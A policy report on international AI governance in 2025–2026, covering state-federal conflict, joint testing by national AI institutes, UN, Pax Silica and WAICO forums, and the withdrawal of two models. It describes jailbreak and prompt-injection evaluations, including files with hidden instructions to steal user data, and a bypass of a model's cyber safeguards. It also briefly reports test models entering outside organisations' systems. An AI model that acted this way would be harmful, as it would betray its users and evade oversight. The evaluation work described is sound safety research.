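The main pressure on California and New York comes from the federal government. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national standard. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes the order's criticism of "50 discordant" state standards. The order created the Justice Department task force whose targets include California's laws, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws the administration considers too burdensome.

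An executive order cannot repeal a state law. The administration needs a court to strike the law down or Congress to override it, and Congress had already failed in 2025 to pass a moratorium on state AI laws. New York's governor signed the first version of the RAISE Act eight days after the order. The order may still discourage other states from passing AI laws, especially states that depend more on federal money.

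The administration has a point about duplication, since a developer gains nothing from following two definitions of the same event. The harm from a dangerous model can also cross state borders. California's SB 53 similarly barred cities and counties from passing new rules on catastrophic risks from frontier developers, but it replaced local rules with a state law. If the courts struck down the state laws before Congress acted, American developers would lose the nearest thing they have to a common minimum standard, with nothing to replace it.

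Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the federal government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice, partly because the Commerce Department used export controls that same month to make Anthropic withdraw two models.

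The federal framework and the state laws mostly cover different things. Early access to a model could help federal officials find a dangerous ability before the public gets it, and neither state law provides for such access. The state laws require developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. A promise of early access would not pass California's test for a federal substitute, because it sets no standard for reporting incidents.

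### What the differences cost

Nobody has a good measure of what these differences cost frontier developers. Faveri and colleagues found that companies are unsure which rules apply to them and which auditors to hire, but the financial cost of this uncertainty is hard to estimate.

Staff costs are probably modest for the largest companies. If meeting several sets of rules took 20 extra employees at $500,000 a year each, the total of $10 million would be 2 percent of revenue for the smallest company that California counts as large, but only 0.05 percent for one that earns $20 billion. This supports United Nations University's concern that fragmentation favours the biggest firms, at least over companies just above California's threshold. California's lighter duties for smaller developers reduce that problem but weaken oversight.

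Delayed releases in the EU are easier to observe. Google opened its Bard chatbot to users in the United States and Britain in March 2023, but not in the EU until July, after Ireland's privacy regulator raised concerns. Apple brought its AI features to iPhones in the EU about five months after their American release and blamed the delay on the EU's competition rules. Meta's licences barred companies based in the EU from using some of its models that could process images.

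These cases show that companies do withhold products by region, but they all began before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models applied. They are evidence about privacy and competition law, and about companies that had an interest in blaming regulators, rather than about harm done by the AI Act.

Testing requirements initially delayed some Chinese models and drove some companies out of generative AI, according to Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, cited in Mint's *China is moving fast on AI. It's also keeping it in line*. Chinese institutions still produced 35 notable models in 2025, compared with 59 in the United States. The rules evidently did not stop China from competing, although nobody knows how many models it would have produced without them.

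The draft export controls would treat running a covered model on foreign computers as exporting technology, although a company that owned those computers might get automatic permission. A Chinese developer with European customers could then need its own government's approval to provide the model abroad, and would also have to satisfy the AI Office before selling it. The draft exempts open-source technology that is already public, so anyone could continue to use the models that Chinese companies have released for download.

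## Joint testing by national AI institutes

Two countries may both require developers to test whether a model can help with cyberattacks. If one country's testers score a model at 90 and the other's score it at 80, nobody can tell whether the two requirements offer the same protection. A network of government institutes has worked on this problem since November 2024.

### How "safety" left the network's name

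Nine countries and the European Commission founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Most members are technical bodies that study and test AI, though the Commission's AI Office is also a regulator. Under the network's *Mission Statement* (2024), members would share research and test results "as appropriate", so a member could share nothing without breaking its commitment.

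The two best-known institutes soon changed direction. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, to focus on dangers such as cyberattacks, weapons and crime. In June the Trump administration turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* lists among its new duties guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. That duty is awkward for a body that also helps design tests foreign regulators might use. The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

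The network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Its membership stayed the same.

China has never belonged to the network. Its nearest counterpart to the member institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which a group of Chinese research institutions launched in February 2025, partly to represent the country in international discussions. In July 2026 a Chinese state research academy invited organisations around the world to pool their testing resources, as Tanner, Kerry and colleagues report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026).

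### One model, three scores

In the network's pilot exercise in October and November 2024, American, British and Singaporean teams tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone can download. The teams wanted to compare their own methods, so they chose well-known tests, at least two of which were probably too easy for the model. One test consisted of school maths problems. Another checked reading comprehension and included questions that the text did not answer, to see whether the model would make something up.

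| Team | Maths problems (% correct) | Reading comprehension (score out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4 | 82.7 |

On the maths problems, all three teams showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The American and Singaporean teams used the same examples, but their first scores differed by 6.5 points. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, the teams shared their code and found two causes. Their software extracted the model's final answer differently, and they had set different limits on the length of its reasoning. Once they aligned these details, with no change to the model, Singapore's score came within 0.2 points of the American one, and the model's apparent error rate fell from about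 10 percent to 4 percent.

The American and British teams knowingly used different instructions for the reading test. The Americans had the model reason before answering and spent extra time improving their instructions. The model scored more than 9 points higher in their test than in the British one.

A gap of that size could decide whether a developer may sell its model. If three countries each required a score of at least 80 on the reading test, their laws would be identical, but the model would pass in the United States and fail in Britain and Singapore. Two countries could also set different pass marks and be equally strict in practice. Claims of functional equivalence therefore depend on testing details that legislatures are unlikely to write into law.

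None of the three reading scores was wrong. A tester who wants to know whether a model could help build a weapon should work hard to get the best performance out of it, because a determined criminal would do the same. Plain instructions are better for predicting how often the model will mislead an ordinary user. Regulators would have to agree on a test's purpose before they could agree on its settings.

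### Ten languages and an automated grader

The American team also tested Llama in 14 languages and found that it did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili. The network's next exercise, in early 2025, examined whether safeguards are also weaker in languages other than English. Vij, Chua and colleagues describe it in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026). Singapore's institute ran two downloadable models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, including Farsi, Japanese, Kiswahili and Telugu. The requests concerned privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and "jailbreaks", which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards.

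On average, human reviewers judged 85.1 percent of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7 percent of the other's. Results in other languages were within about 10 to 15 percent of the English ones. The models did worst on jailbreaks, and at least one of them gave acceptable answers only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili.

The exercise also tested a cheaper way of grading answers, using another language model. This grader disagreed with the human reviewers on 18.9 percent of answers in Japanese, 15 percent in Telugu and 10.6 percent in Mandarin. It often approved answers that began with a warning but then gave the harmful information. These disagreement rates are as large as many of the differences between languages that the exercise was meant to measure, so a government that relied on the grader alone could easily rank the languages wrongly.

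People also disagree for legal and cultural reasons. A prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* was meant to test whether a model would help infringe copyright. The Canadian reviewers pointed out that the poem's copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so helping was legal there. The same question can have different right answers in countries with different laws.

### Agents that use tools

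In July 2025 the network published results from tests of AI agents, which can take actions such as sending an email or moving money. Nine members took part. The United States did not, although the testers used American code for one of the hacking tests.

Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Two agents attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages, using simulated tools to prevent real harm. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. Others were innocent but led the agent to a file with hidden instructions to steal the user's data. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports average pass rates of about 46 percent for the larger model and 23 percent for the smaller one. Developers have since released far more capable agents, so the lessons about method remain more relevant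 than these scores.

An agent can appear safe because it is incompetent. The smaller model had a higher pass rate in Farsi than in English on tasks involving sensitive information. The Canadian team that reviewed the Farsi results concluded that the model was worse at following hidden instructions in Farsi, and expected such agents to become less safe as their Farsi improved. The pass rate can also make an agent look less safe than it is, because refusing a harmless request counted as a failure.

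The two automated graders did worse than the one in the earlier exercise. Depending on the language, one disagreed with the human reviewers on 15 to 36 percent of tasks and the other on 23 to 41 percent. The reviewers' figures also sometimes vary within the joint report, which puts the larger model's English pass rate at 57 percent in the Canadian team's chapter and 60 percent in the French team's. Agreeing on how to count tasks that nobody could score might prevent such differences.

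The British, Australian and EU teams ran the hacking tests on two other models. They tried each task ten times and varied one setting at a time. Doubling the amount of text an agent could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (word fragments), barely changed its success rate. Repeating the tasks mattered much more. In a set of 79 tasks, one model succeeded in some attempts and failed in others on 45 tasks, and the other did so on 39, so results from a single attempt at each task would have depended heavily on luck. The fraud and leak tests were run only once in each language, so small differences between countries' results on those tests mean very little.

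By October 2026 the network had published no further joint exercise, according to Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*

### Testing models before release

The joint exercises mostly used models that anyone could already download. A government needs access to a developer's unreleased model to find a dangerous ability before the public can use it, and few of the network's members are known to have had that access.

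The American centre has the widest known access. It signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, and with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards, so testers can see what a model could do for someone who bypassed the safeguards. But the companies take part voluntarily, and the centre has no permanent basis in law, as Tom's Hardware reports in *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

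The British institute also tests unreleased models by agreement with developers. In late 2024 it and its American counterpart tested an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, and published joint reports. Institutes can therefore share findings across borders when developers and governments allow it.

They are not obliged to do so, and American results have become harder to see. The May 2026 announcement mentions evaluators from across the US government and testing in classified settings, but no foreign partners. The centre has since stopped publishing its assessments of AI systems, according to the Associated Press in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). Former officials said the White House had asked the centre's leaders to report informally to one of its offices. The centre has no permanent director and receives $10 million a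 year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. It still publishes advice on methods, including a draft on which NIST is taking comments until February 2027, so other members can learn how it tests, but they cannot see its results.

The federal framework for early access to models has made this even less clear. Tanner and colleagues note that the June 2026 order gives the leading roles to the Treasury and two security agencies, and doesn't say whether the centre will test the models that developers hand over. The White House finalised the framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A foreign regulator therefore cannot judge what it means for a model to have gone through the American process.

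The EU's AI Office has the strongest legal powers of any member of the network. It can demand access to a model, evaluate it and order it off the European market. Those powers come from European law. The US government likewise used its own export controls when it made Anthropic withdraw two models. The network itself cannot compel a developer to provide a model, and it cannot block a release or bind its members.

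### A common technical layer

The network can make tests easier to compare. In July 2026 the network, now abbreviated NAAIMES, completed its first best-practice guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The guide tells outside evaluators to define a test's purpose, control the settings and scoring rules, and keep proper logs, as UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) explains. These practices would have prevented much of the confusion in the pilot. The members plan to agree on guidance for testing agents next.

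Canada's institute wants evaluators to publish their aims and methods but withhold dangerous details, such as the questions in a test about biological weapons. This is sensible, but other countries then can't fully repeat the most important tests from public documents. Members would need a confidential way to exchange the missing parts, as aviation authorities exchange protected material about aircraft.

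The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, advocated such institutes in July 2026, arguing that they could form a federated public infrastructure in which each serves its own region but uses compatible methods and reporting standards. Political agreement on AI will be slow, but technical cooperation can start without it. The pilot supports this argument, since three governments with no common AI law resolved a disagreement about a test by comparing code. Pragmatic pluralism needs this kind of work because a regulator can't accept a foreign test result without knowing how the testers produced it.

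The Atlantic Council also warns that rich countries dominate AI governance, and the joint exercises show how this can happen even in a network meant to include other countries. Adan and colleagues found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models. Kenya reviewed and analysed the Kiswahili answers in the multilingual exercise. In the agent exercise, it wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but Singapore ran them and designed the scoring. The automated graders were least reliable in Hindi, Telugu and Kiswahili.

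Like Kenya, Canada has no record of running models in the exercises, so money alone doesn't explain the division of labour. Adan and colleagues can't tell whether the two countries chose their roles. They recommend that every participant get direct access to the models and lead part of an exercise. Kenya's institute would then be better able to check a foreign developer's claims itself, instead of relying on Singapore or Britain.

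China's absence from the network is a more serious weakness for frontier safety, because China trains many of the world's most capable models. The UN's new scientific panel, by contrast, draws members from every region. Western institutes can partly make up for this by downloading and testing Chinese models, and the American centre published an evaluation of DeepSeek's in 2025. But they can do this only after release, when nobody can recall the copies. Beijing also has little reason to trust the American centre's findings, since the centre's official duties include ensuring American dominance of international AI standards. The two governments would have to arrange any shared testing through bilateral talks.

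Joint testing would still depend on developers' consent if China joined. A developer that dislikes a government's findings can refuse to renew a voluntary agreement, and an institute that fears losing access may soften its criticism. Tanner and colleagues report that participants in a July 2026 policy dialogue wanted independent evaluators in addition to the government institutes. Independent evaluators could keep publishing if a government silenced its own testers, but they too would need developers' permission unless a law guaranteed access.

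## The United Nations, Pax Silica and the World AI Cooperation Organization

China's absence from the testing network reflects a wider division. Over three weeks in June and July 2026, the United States, the United Nations and China each brought governments together around a different idea of what AI cooperation is for. Pax Silica, the American group, aims to secure supplies of chips and minerals. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance covers almost every aspect of AI and is open to all member states. China's World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) promises developing countries training and access to technology.

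A pragmatic pluralist might call this a division of labour. It could also be the start of two camps, each with its own hardware and technical standards.

| | UN Global Dialogue | Pax Silica | WAICO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convener | General Assembly | US State Department | Chinese government |
| Participants | All 193 UN members | 24 signatories in June 2026 | 38 signatories by November 2026 |
| Main subject | AI governance in general | Supply of chips, minerals and AI equipment | Training, access to AI and technical standards |
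| Legal basis | UN resolution | Nonbinding declaration | Intergovernmental agreement |
| Next step | Second session in May 2027 | Trial at Panama's ports | More ratifications |

### What governments wanted from the UN

The General Assembly set up the dialogue to follow through on the Global Digital Compact of 2024. Tanner and colleagues describe the first session, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, as the first international AI forum that brought together all 193 members, along with companies, academics and campaigners. The United States took part only at working level, and its speaker emphasised adoption and economic growth. The EU's representative warned against a race to the bottom.

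The organisers had consulted for six months beforehand and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first.

Governments need trained staff to enforce safety rules, so the ranking doesn't show that they are indifferent to safety. But the split between governments and the other groups matters to anyone who hopes the UN will produce safety rules, because only governments adopt its resolutions.

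The session also heard the first report of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The panel has 40 members from all five UN regions, and its co-chairs are the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. It warned that policymakers need evidence to govern AI, but that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear. It found more than 40 types of AI governance instrument around the world, most of them voluntary and many of them company policies, as Chatham House notes.

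The co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the panel's evidence. That probably makes the findings easier for rival governments to accept. But it leaves participants in the dialogue to decide how to respond, and the General Assembly has authorised only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

The panel estimates that the capacity of AI agents for software tasks doubles every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling the agents lag behind. At that rate, their capacity will be 2.7 to 5.7 times as great when the delegates meet again after ten months.

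### Chips, minerals and a small budget

The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 with a nonbinding declaration. Ten more partners joined at a second summit in June 2026: Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, the EU, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands and Panama. That brought the total to 24. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, endorsed the principles in a separate statement.

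The first funding notice followed in July. It offers three awards of $1 million to $50 million each, for a total of at most $150 million, which is less than the cost of one modern chip factory. The money will support a digital platform that verifies where chips, AI equipment and minerals come from and speeds their shipment through customs. Panama's ports will try it first.

Tanner and colleagues report that several participants in a July policy dialogue asked what Pax Silica has to offer, since it has no public roadmap. Many signatories wanted reassurance that they could keep using American frontier models. The US government had made Anthropic withdraw two of them in June, so membership evidently doesn't guarantee access.

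Pax Silica does not try to regulate AI models. The June summit produced a statement on AI policy, which the United States and 34 other countries signed, but the statement favours growth and doesn't commit anyone to safety rules. A country could therefore belong to Pax Silica and have strict AI laws, as the EU does, or hardly any.

### What WAICO's members signed

Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO in July 2025. No country publicly joined until 16 July 2026, when 29 signed in Shanghai, where the organisation will have its headquarters. None of them was a major Western democracy. According to Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body* (2026), the signatories include ten African and twelve Asian countries, as well as Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Brazil, Cuba and Venezuela.

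Eight more countries, including Vietnam, Iran, Tanzania and Georgia, followed at the end of July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November the total was 38.

After the agreement was signed, China's legislature ratified it on 6 November (北京日报, *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定*, 2026). China's foreign ministry said it was the first country to do so (第一财经, *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺*, 2026). Russia's government accepted the agreement by a decree that took effect on 26 November (Клерк.ру, *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*).

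The organisation's aims are much clearer than its members' duties. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) summarises the agreement as a commitment to cooperation and to AI that is beneficial, safe and fair. The RCC, a group of communications authorities in former Soviet states, lists three main functions in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026): harmonising technical standards, helping systems work together and supporting open-source AI. Клерк.ру, a Russian business site, adds joint research and the coordination of national strategies.

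These are tasks for the organisation, and none of them requires a member to test a model, report an accident or change its law. Participants in the July dialogue thought WAICO was more about appearances than clear commitments. Its work on standards could become important later, for instance if members agreed on a safety test and then refused to buy models that failed it.

President Xi Jinping made the most concrete promises the day after the signing. China will provide 5,000 places on AI courses for developing countries over five years and help 30 countries use its weather-warning system. It will also open AI cooperation centres with regional bodies, including ASEAN and the African Union. Even if all 5,000 places went to WAICO's other 37 signatories, each would get only about 27 a year, which could help a small ministry but wouldn't close the gap between Togo and China.

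Supporters see WAICO as a correction to bodies that rich countries designed for themselves. Xiong (2026), in *When the South Writes Its Own AI Rules*, argues that developing states need the means to build and govern AI before they need rules for frontier systems they don't make. The newsletter aicentral, in *China Plants The Flag*, cites a comparison of WAICO with 15 other AI governance bodies, in which none of the eight Western or like-minded bodies put development at the centre of its work. Governments had told the UN that capacity-building was their priority, so China had found an unmet demand.

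Critics think China's motives are selfish. The Strategist's *Keep an eye on China’s AI governance offensive* argues that Beijing wants to catch up technologically and export illiberal values. Ukraine's foreign intelligence service, whose assessment appears in LB.ua's *Китай просуває власну модель управління ШІ через нову міжнародну організацію СЗРУ* (2026), expects China to turn access to its AI into long-term influence without direct political pressure. Ukraine is not neutral about an organisation that Russia helped to found, but the mechanism is plausible, because a government that trains its officials on Chinese systems and adopts matching standards will find it expensive to switch.

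The Strategist also notes that China and Russia's 2008 proposal for a treaty against weapons in space attracted few supporters. WAICO already has more support, with 38 signatures in four months, but it offers training, which is easier to agree to than giving up weapons.

### Are these camps?

Almost every government in Pax Silica or WAICO also has a seat in the UN dialogue. Far fewer belong to both of the smaller groups. At least one, Kazakhstan, joined Pax Silica in June and signed the WAICO agreement three weeks later, so neither group required exclusive membership at the time.

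Most countries have joined neither Pax Silica nor WAICO. As of June, 23 states and the EU had signed Pax Silica. Adding WAICO's 38 signatories, and counting Kazakhstan once because it signed both, gives at most 60 states. At least 133 of the UN's 193 members have therefore not signed either document in their own right. Some of these are EU countries that take part through the Union, but most have no tie to either group.

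Other memberships also cross the divide. Kenya and South Africa are founders of WAICO. Kenya also helped found the testing network that began in San Francisco. South Africa joined Germany and the EU, which are both in Pax Silica, in a September appeal for human control of AI.

ASEAN is a useful test because its members deal with both powers. Five of the eleven signed the WAICO agreement on the first day. The Business Times' *What the new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization means for businesses* attributes the split to different development needs, regulatory priorities and technology partners, and doubts that the members have clearly divided into sides. Vietnam and Brunei signed two weeks later. Governments seem to be choosing what suits them, much as the Cambridge researchers would predict.

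The two groups also do different things. Ukraine's intelligence service, though suspicious of WAICO, points out that WAICO concentrates on rules and training while Pax Silica protects supply chains. In principle, a country could buy chips through Pax Silica and train its civil servants through WAICO.

Although Pax Silica and WAICO cover different subjects, neither is known to adjust to the other, so they don't yet amount to polycentric governance. Some of their activity is openly competitive. In his July speech, Xi criticised governments for stretching national security too far in AI, an obvious reference to American limits on China's access to chips. Participants in the July dialogue feared that the two groups together would encourage people to see AI governance as a contest between two sides. They also thought the United States and China might adopt separate standards for AI agents.

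Early signs of a firmer split between the camps could appear in Pax Silica's shipping platform. A system that verifies a chip's origin can speed up trade, but it can also make it easier to exclude buyers who use Chinese equipment. The division of labour would end if Kazakhstan had to leave WAICO to keep its access to American chips, or if WAICO's members adopted a technical standard that only Chinese systems could meet.

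Tanner and colleagues note that, for now, several firms have turned to Chinese models where American ones are less accessible or affordable, or use some of each. Technical bodies also still bring the sides together. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes a new group at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, that will work on verifying the identity of AI agents. Its backers include the Chinese companies Huawei and China Mobile, the French company Thales, and the French and South Korean governments.

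APEC is another place where Washington and Beijing meet. China chaired it in 2026 and organised a series of meetings in July on AI literacy, data for economic growth and the use of AI in industry. Rivals can agree on such subjects without giving up much, so the programme is little evidence of whether the two powers could agree to restrain AI.

### How much the other states can decide

According to the scientific panel, the United States has roughly 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15 percent, which is why those two powers matter so much. All other countries share the remaining 10 percent.

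Suppose governments agreed on a safety limit for training large models, and every participant enforced it on the machines attributed to it in those figures.

| Who joins the agreement | Share of computing power it covers |
|---|---|
| Every country except the United States and China | About 10% |
| Every country except the United States | About 25% |
| Every country except China | About 85% |
| Every country | 100% |

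An agreement among 191 UN members would therefore leave out nine-tenths of this computing power. Adding China would still leave out the American share, which is three-quarters of the total, so no coalition without the United States could control most frontier training. A coalition without China would cover far more, but it would exclude a country whose companies build some of the most capable models and publish many of them for anyone to download.

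Pooling resources changes this only a little. Chatham House recommends "compute coalitions", in which countries share machines and expertise to depend less on the United States and China. Brazil, for example, supports 100 joint research projects with Latin American and African partners. But even if every country outside the United States and China pooled its largest machines, the total would be two-thirds of China's. That would be enough to train useful models for local languages, and perhaps some advanced models, but not to lead AI development.

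States also have sources of influence other than computing power. The Netherlands has very little computing power, but the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. The EU can fine a foreign developer or shut it out of a large market. States can also decide how hospitals, courts and schools use AI, wherever the model was trained. The panel traces the AI divide to a lack of influence over how the technology develops, and its remedies include skilled people and competent public administration as well as hardware.

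Some of this influence is hard to use independently. The Dutch government restricted sales of chipmaking machines to China partly because of American pressure, and it has now joined an American-led supply-chain group. A country that controls a bottleneck may support an ally's policy more often than its own.

Like ASEAN's members, the other states have considerable power over the use and sale of AI but little over what developers train.

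### Twenty countries ask for human control

In September 2026, twenty countries and the EU tried to influence the development of AI as well as its use by calling for AI to be kept under human control, possibly through a global oversight body. The signatories included Germany, South Africa, Canada, Australia, the United Arab Emirates and Singapore, according to The Indian Express's *AI global governance needs China to sign on*. The United States, China and India did not sign.

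At the UN Security Council that month, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, had already rejected any centralised international control of AI. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI warned the Council that AI could endanger humanity or escape its control. Days later Trump announced a voluntary accord in which companies made what he called "morally binding" promises of internal monitoring, outside auditors and independent oversight by their boards.

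China is less hostile to international institutions. It supports a leading role for the UN, and Xi said in his July speech that AI must always remain under human control. China may therefore have refused to sign more because of the proposed oversight body, or because of who had written the text, than because of the principle. WAICO gives Beijing a forum where it has much more influence over the wording.

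On the panel's figures, the signatories account for at most a tenth of the computing power that their proposal would most need to cover. They could still press developers by requiring evidence of human control as a condition of sale in all their markets. The call will have more effect if they do this than if they wait for the United States and China to join.

The Indian Express column, by a defence and technology adviser, suggests that the middle powers build an arrangement that the United States and China can join later. It would combine national laws, shared thresholds for testing and compulsory reporting of incidents across borders, with international verification only for the most capable systems. The column warns that China may build a rival bloc with its own standards if it is left out.

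### The UN as conductor

Few UN officials expect a treaty. Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, told the ITU's summit in July that agreement among 193 states was almost impossible. Tomas Lamanauskas, the ITU's deputy head, said binding global rules were essentially out of reach in the current political climate, as Stokel-Walker reports. Lamanauskas instead expected national rules with effects abroad and company policies that apply to users everywhere.

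One participant in the July dialogue said the UN's most plausible role was to coordinate existing institutions, like the conductor of an orchestra, without writing new rules for them. A similar proposal from the Geneva session, a "Dialogue of Dialogues", would link regional, technical and diplomatic efforts and let small groups go ahead on problems such as detecting deepfakes. Costa Rica suggested a target of "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027. Countries would agree on terms, comparable risk categories, consistent documents, compatible incident reports and ways to test models in several languages.

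This is modest and mostly achievable. Incident reporting is probably the hardest part, because officials can agree on a common form and still disagree about when a company must fill it in. The EU and California, for example, differ on when the theft of a model counts as an incident.

To coordinate other arrangements, the UN also needs their members to agree to follow its lead. The G7's reporting system for AI developers, which the OECD runs, was updated in May 2026, but the texts that G7 leaders adopted a month later didn't mention the process behind it. If seven allied governments can lose interest in their own arrangement, the UN will struggle to hold the attention of 193. Chatham House says the next secretary-general can't abolish the dialogue alone, because the General Assembly created it, but could neglect it.

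The UN can coordinate through technical standards even when diplomats are deadlocked. In March 2025 the ITU adopted what its backers call the first international standard for benchmarking foundation models, the general-purpose models that many products rely on. Whoever writes a benchmark helps decide what counts as safe. Chinese institutions have understood this better than most Western ones and lead much of the ITU's work on evaluation. Western governments that object to Chinese influence could send more engineers to the ITU's meetings.

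### Waiting for a crisis or a deal

A more pessimistic view is that coordination will never lead to binding rules without a shock. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress may become politically possible only in a crisis, when governments can no longer ignore the consequences of doing nothing. Participants in the July dialogue doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much of substance unless the United States and China first cooperated on specific problems, such as incidents involving downloadable models.

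This goes too far as a claim about all binding rules, because the EU, Vietnam and California have passed binding laws without waiting for a disaster or for Beijing and Washington to agree. It is much stronger as a claim about worldwide limits on frontier training, since China and the United States account for about 90 percent of the relevant computing power and each fears that the other would gain if it held back.

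A deal between them might still not be binding. The Indian Express column describes the UN talks on cyberattacks, which began in 2004. In 2015 a group of experts that included the main adversaries agreed on 11 voluntary norms, such as not attacking critical infrastructure. The talks broke down in 2017, and in 2018 the General Assembly created two rival tracks, one sponsored by Russia and the other backed by the United States. Both reaffirmed the same 11 norms in 2021.

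That history gives reason to hope that rival camps can cooperate, because rival forums kept reaffirming a common text and a single permanent body later replaced the Russian-sponsored track. But the prospects for enforcement are discouraging, since more than twenty years of talks have produced no binding rules. WAICO and Pax Silica don't yet have even a list of shared norms to reaffirm.

There is some common ground to start from. Participants in the July dialogue observed that Chinese AI rules use the same broad categories of risk as the international scientific reports, including deliberate misuse and malfunction. They disagreed about whether Chinese policymakers would take catastrophic risks seriously only after seeing AI that matches humans across most kinds of work, or whether recent American models had already begun to change their minds. Washington and Beijing have also agreed to set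 up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, which would give them a reason to define an incident the same way.

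## AI emergencies that crossed borders in 2026

Washington and Beijing agreed on their incident channel after a summer of AI emergencies that affected other countries. In June, the US government cut foreigners off from two of the most capable models. Between July and September, American developers disclosed that models under test had entered outside organisations' computer systems. Another emergency began in November, when AI systems produced findings about the encryption that protects much of the world's data. In each case, a few people in one country knew first and had to decide whom to tell.

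### Two models withdrawn in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was open to the public and had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for trusted organisations to find and fix software flaws. The programme had grown to about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026).

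Researchers at Amazon found a way around some of Fable's safeguards, and the US government learned of their report. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic not to let any foreign national use either model without a licence. The order covered even the company's own non-citizen employees in the United States (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

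| Date | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The public | Project Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | Nobody | Nobody |
| 26 June | Nobody | Selected US organisations |
| 1 July | The public | Selected US organisations |
| Around September | The public | Also the EU's cybersecurity agency |

The US government did not publish the order, which gave no details of the danger, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Other countries had little reason to expect the order. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department had never before treated access to a model as an export. Since 2009 it had advised companies that foreigners could use software over the internet without an export licence, provided no technology or source code was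 transferred. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada asked a court to overturn the order.

The evidence behind the order was probably too weak to justify it. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that several less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same software flaws that Fable had found for Amazon's researchers. If so, the order stopped foreigners from using Fable for something a Chinese model could already do. Anthropic had a commercial interest in this conclusion. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, but by then Anthropic had added a safeguard that blocked Amazon's method in more than 99 percent of cases, so lifting them may not mean that officials thought the order was wrong.

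The British MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had suddenly lost access to Fable 5 (Nolan, *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, 2026). The immediate harm was probably small, because Fable had been public for only three days and Anthropic's older models still worked. Politicians were more alarmed that Washington could switch off a service their countries might come to depend on. On 15 June, in *Dependence Day?* (2026), the French AI and Digital Council, which advises the government on AI, called for European computing power and frontier research. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool computing power with countries such as Canada and Singapore.

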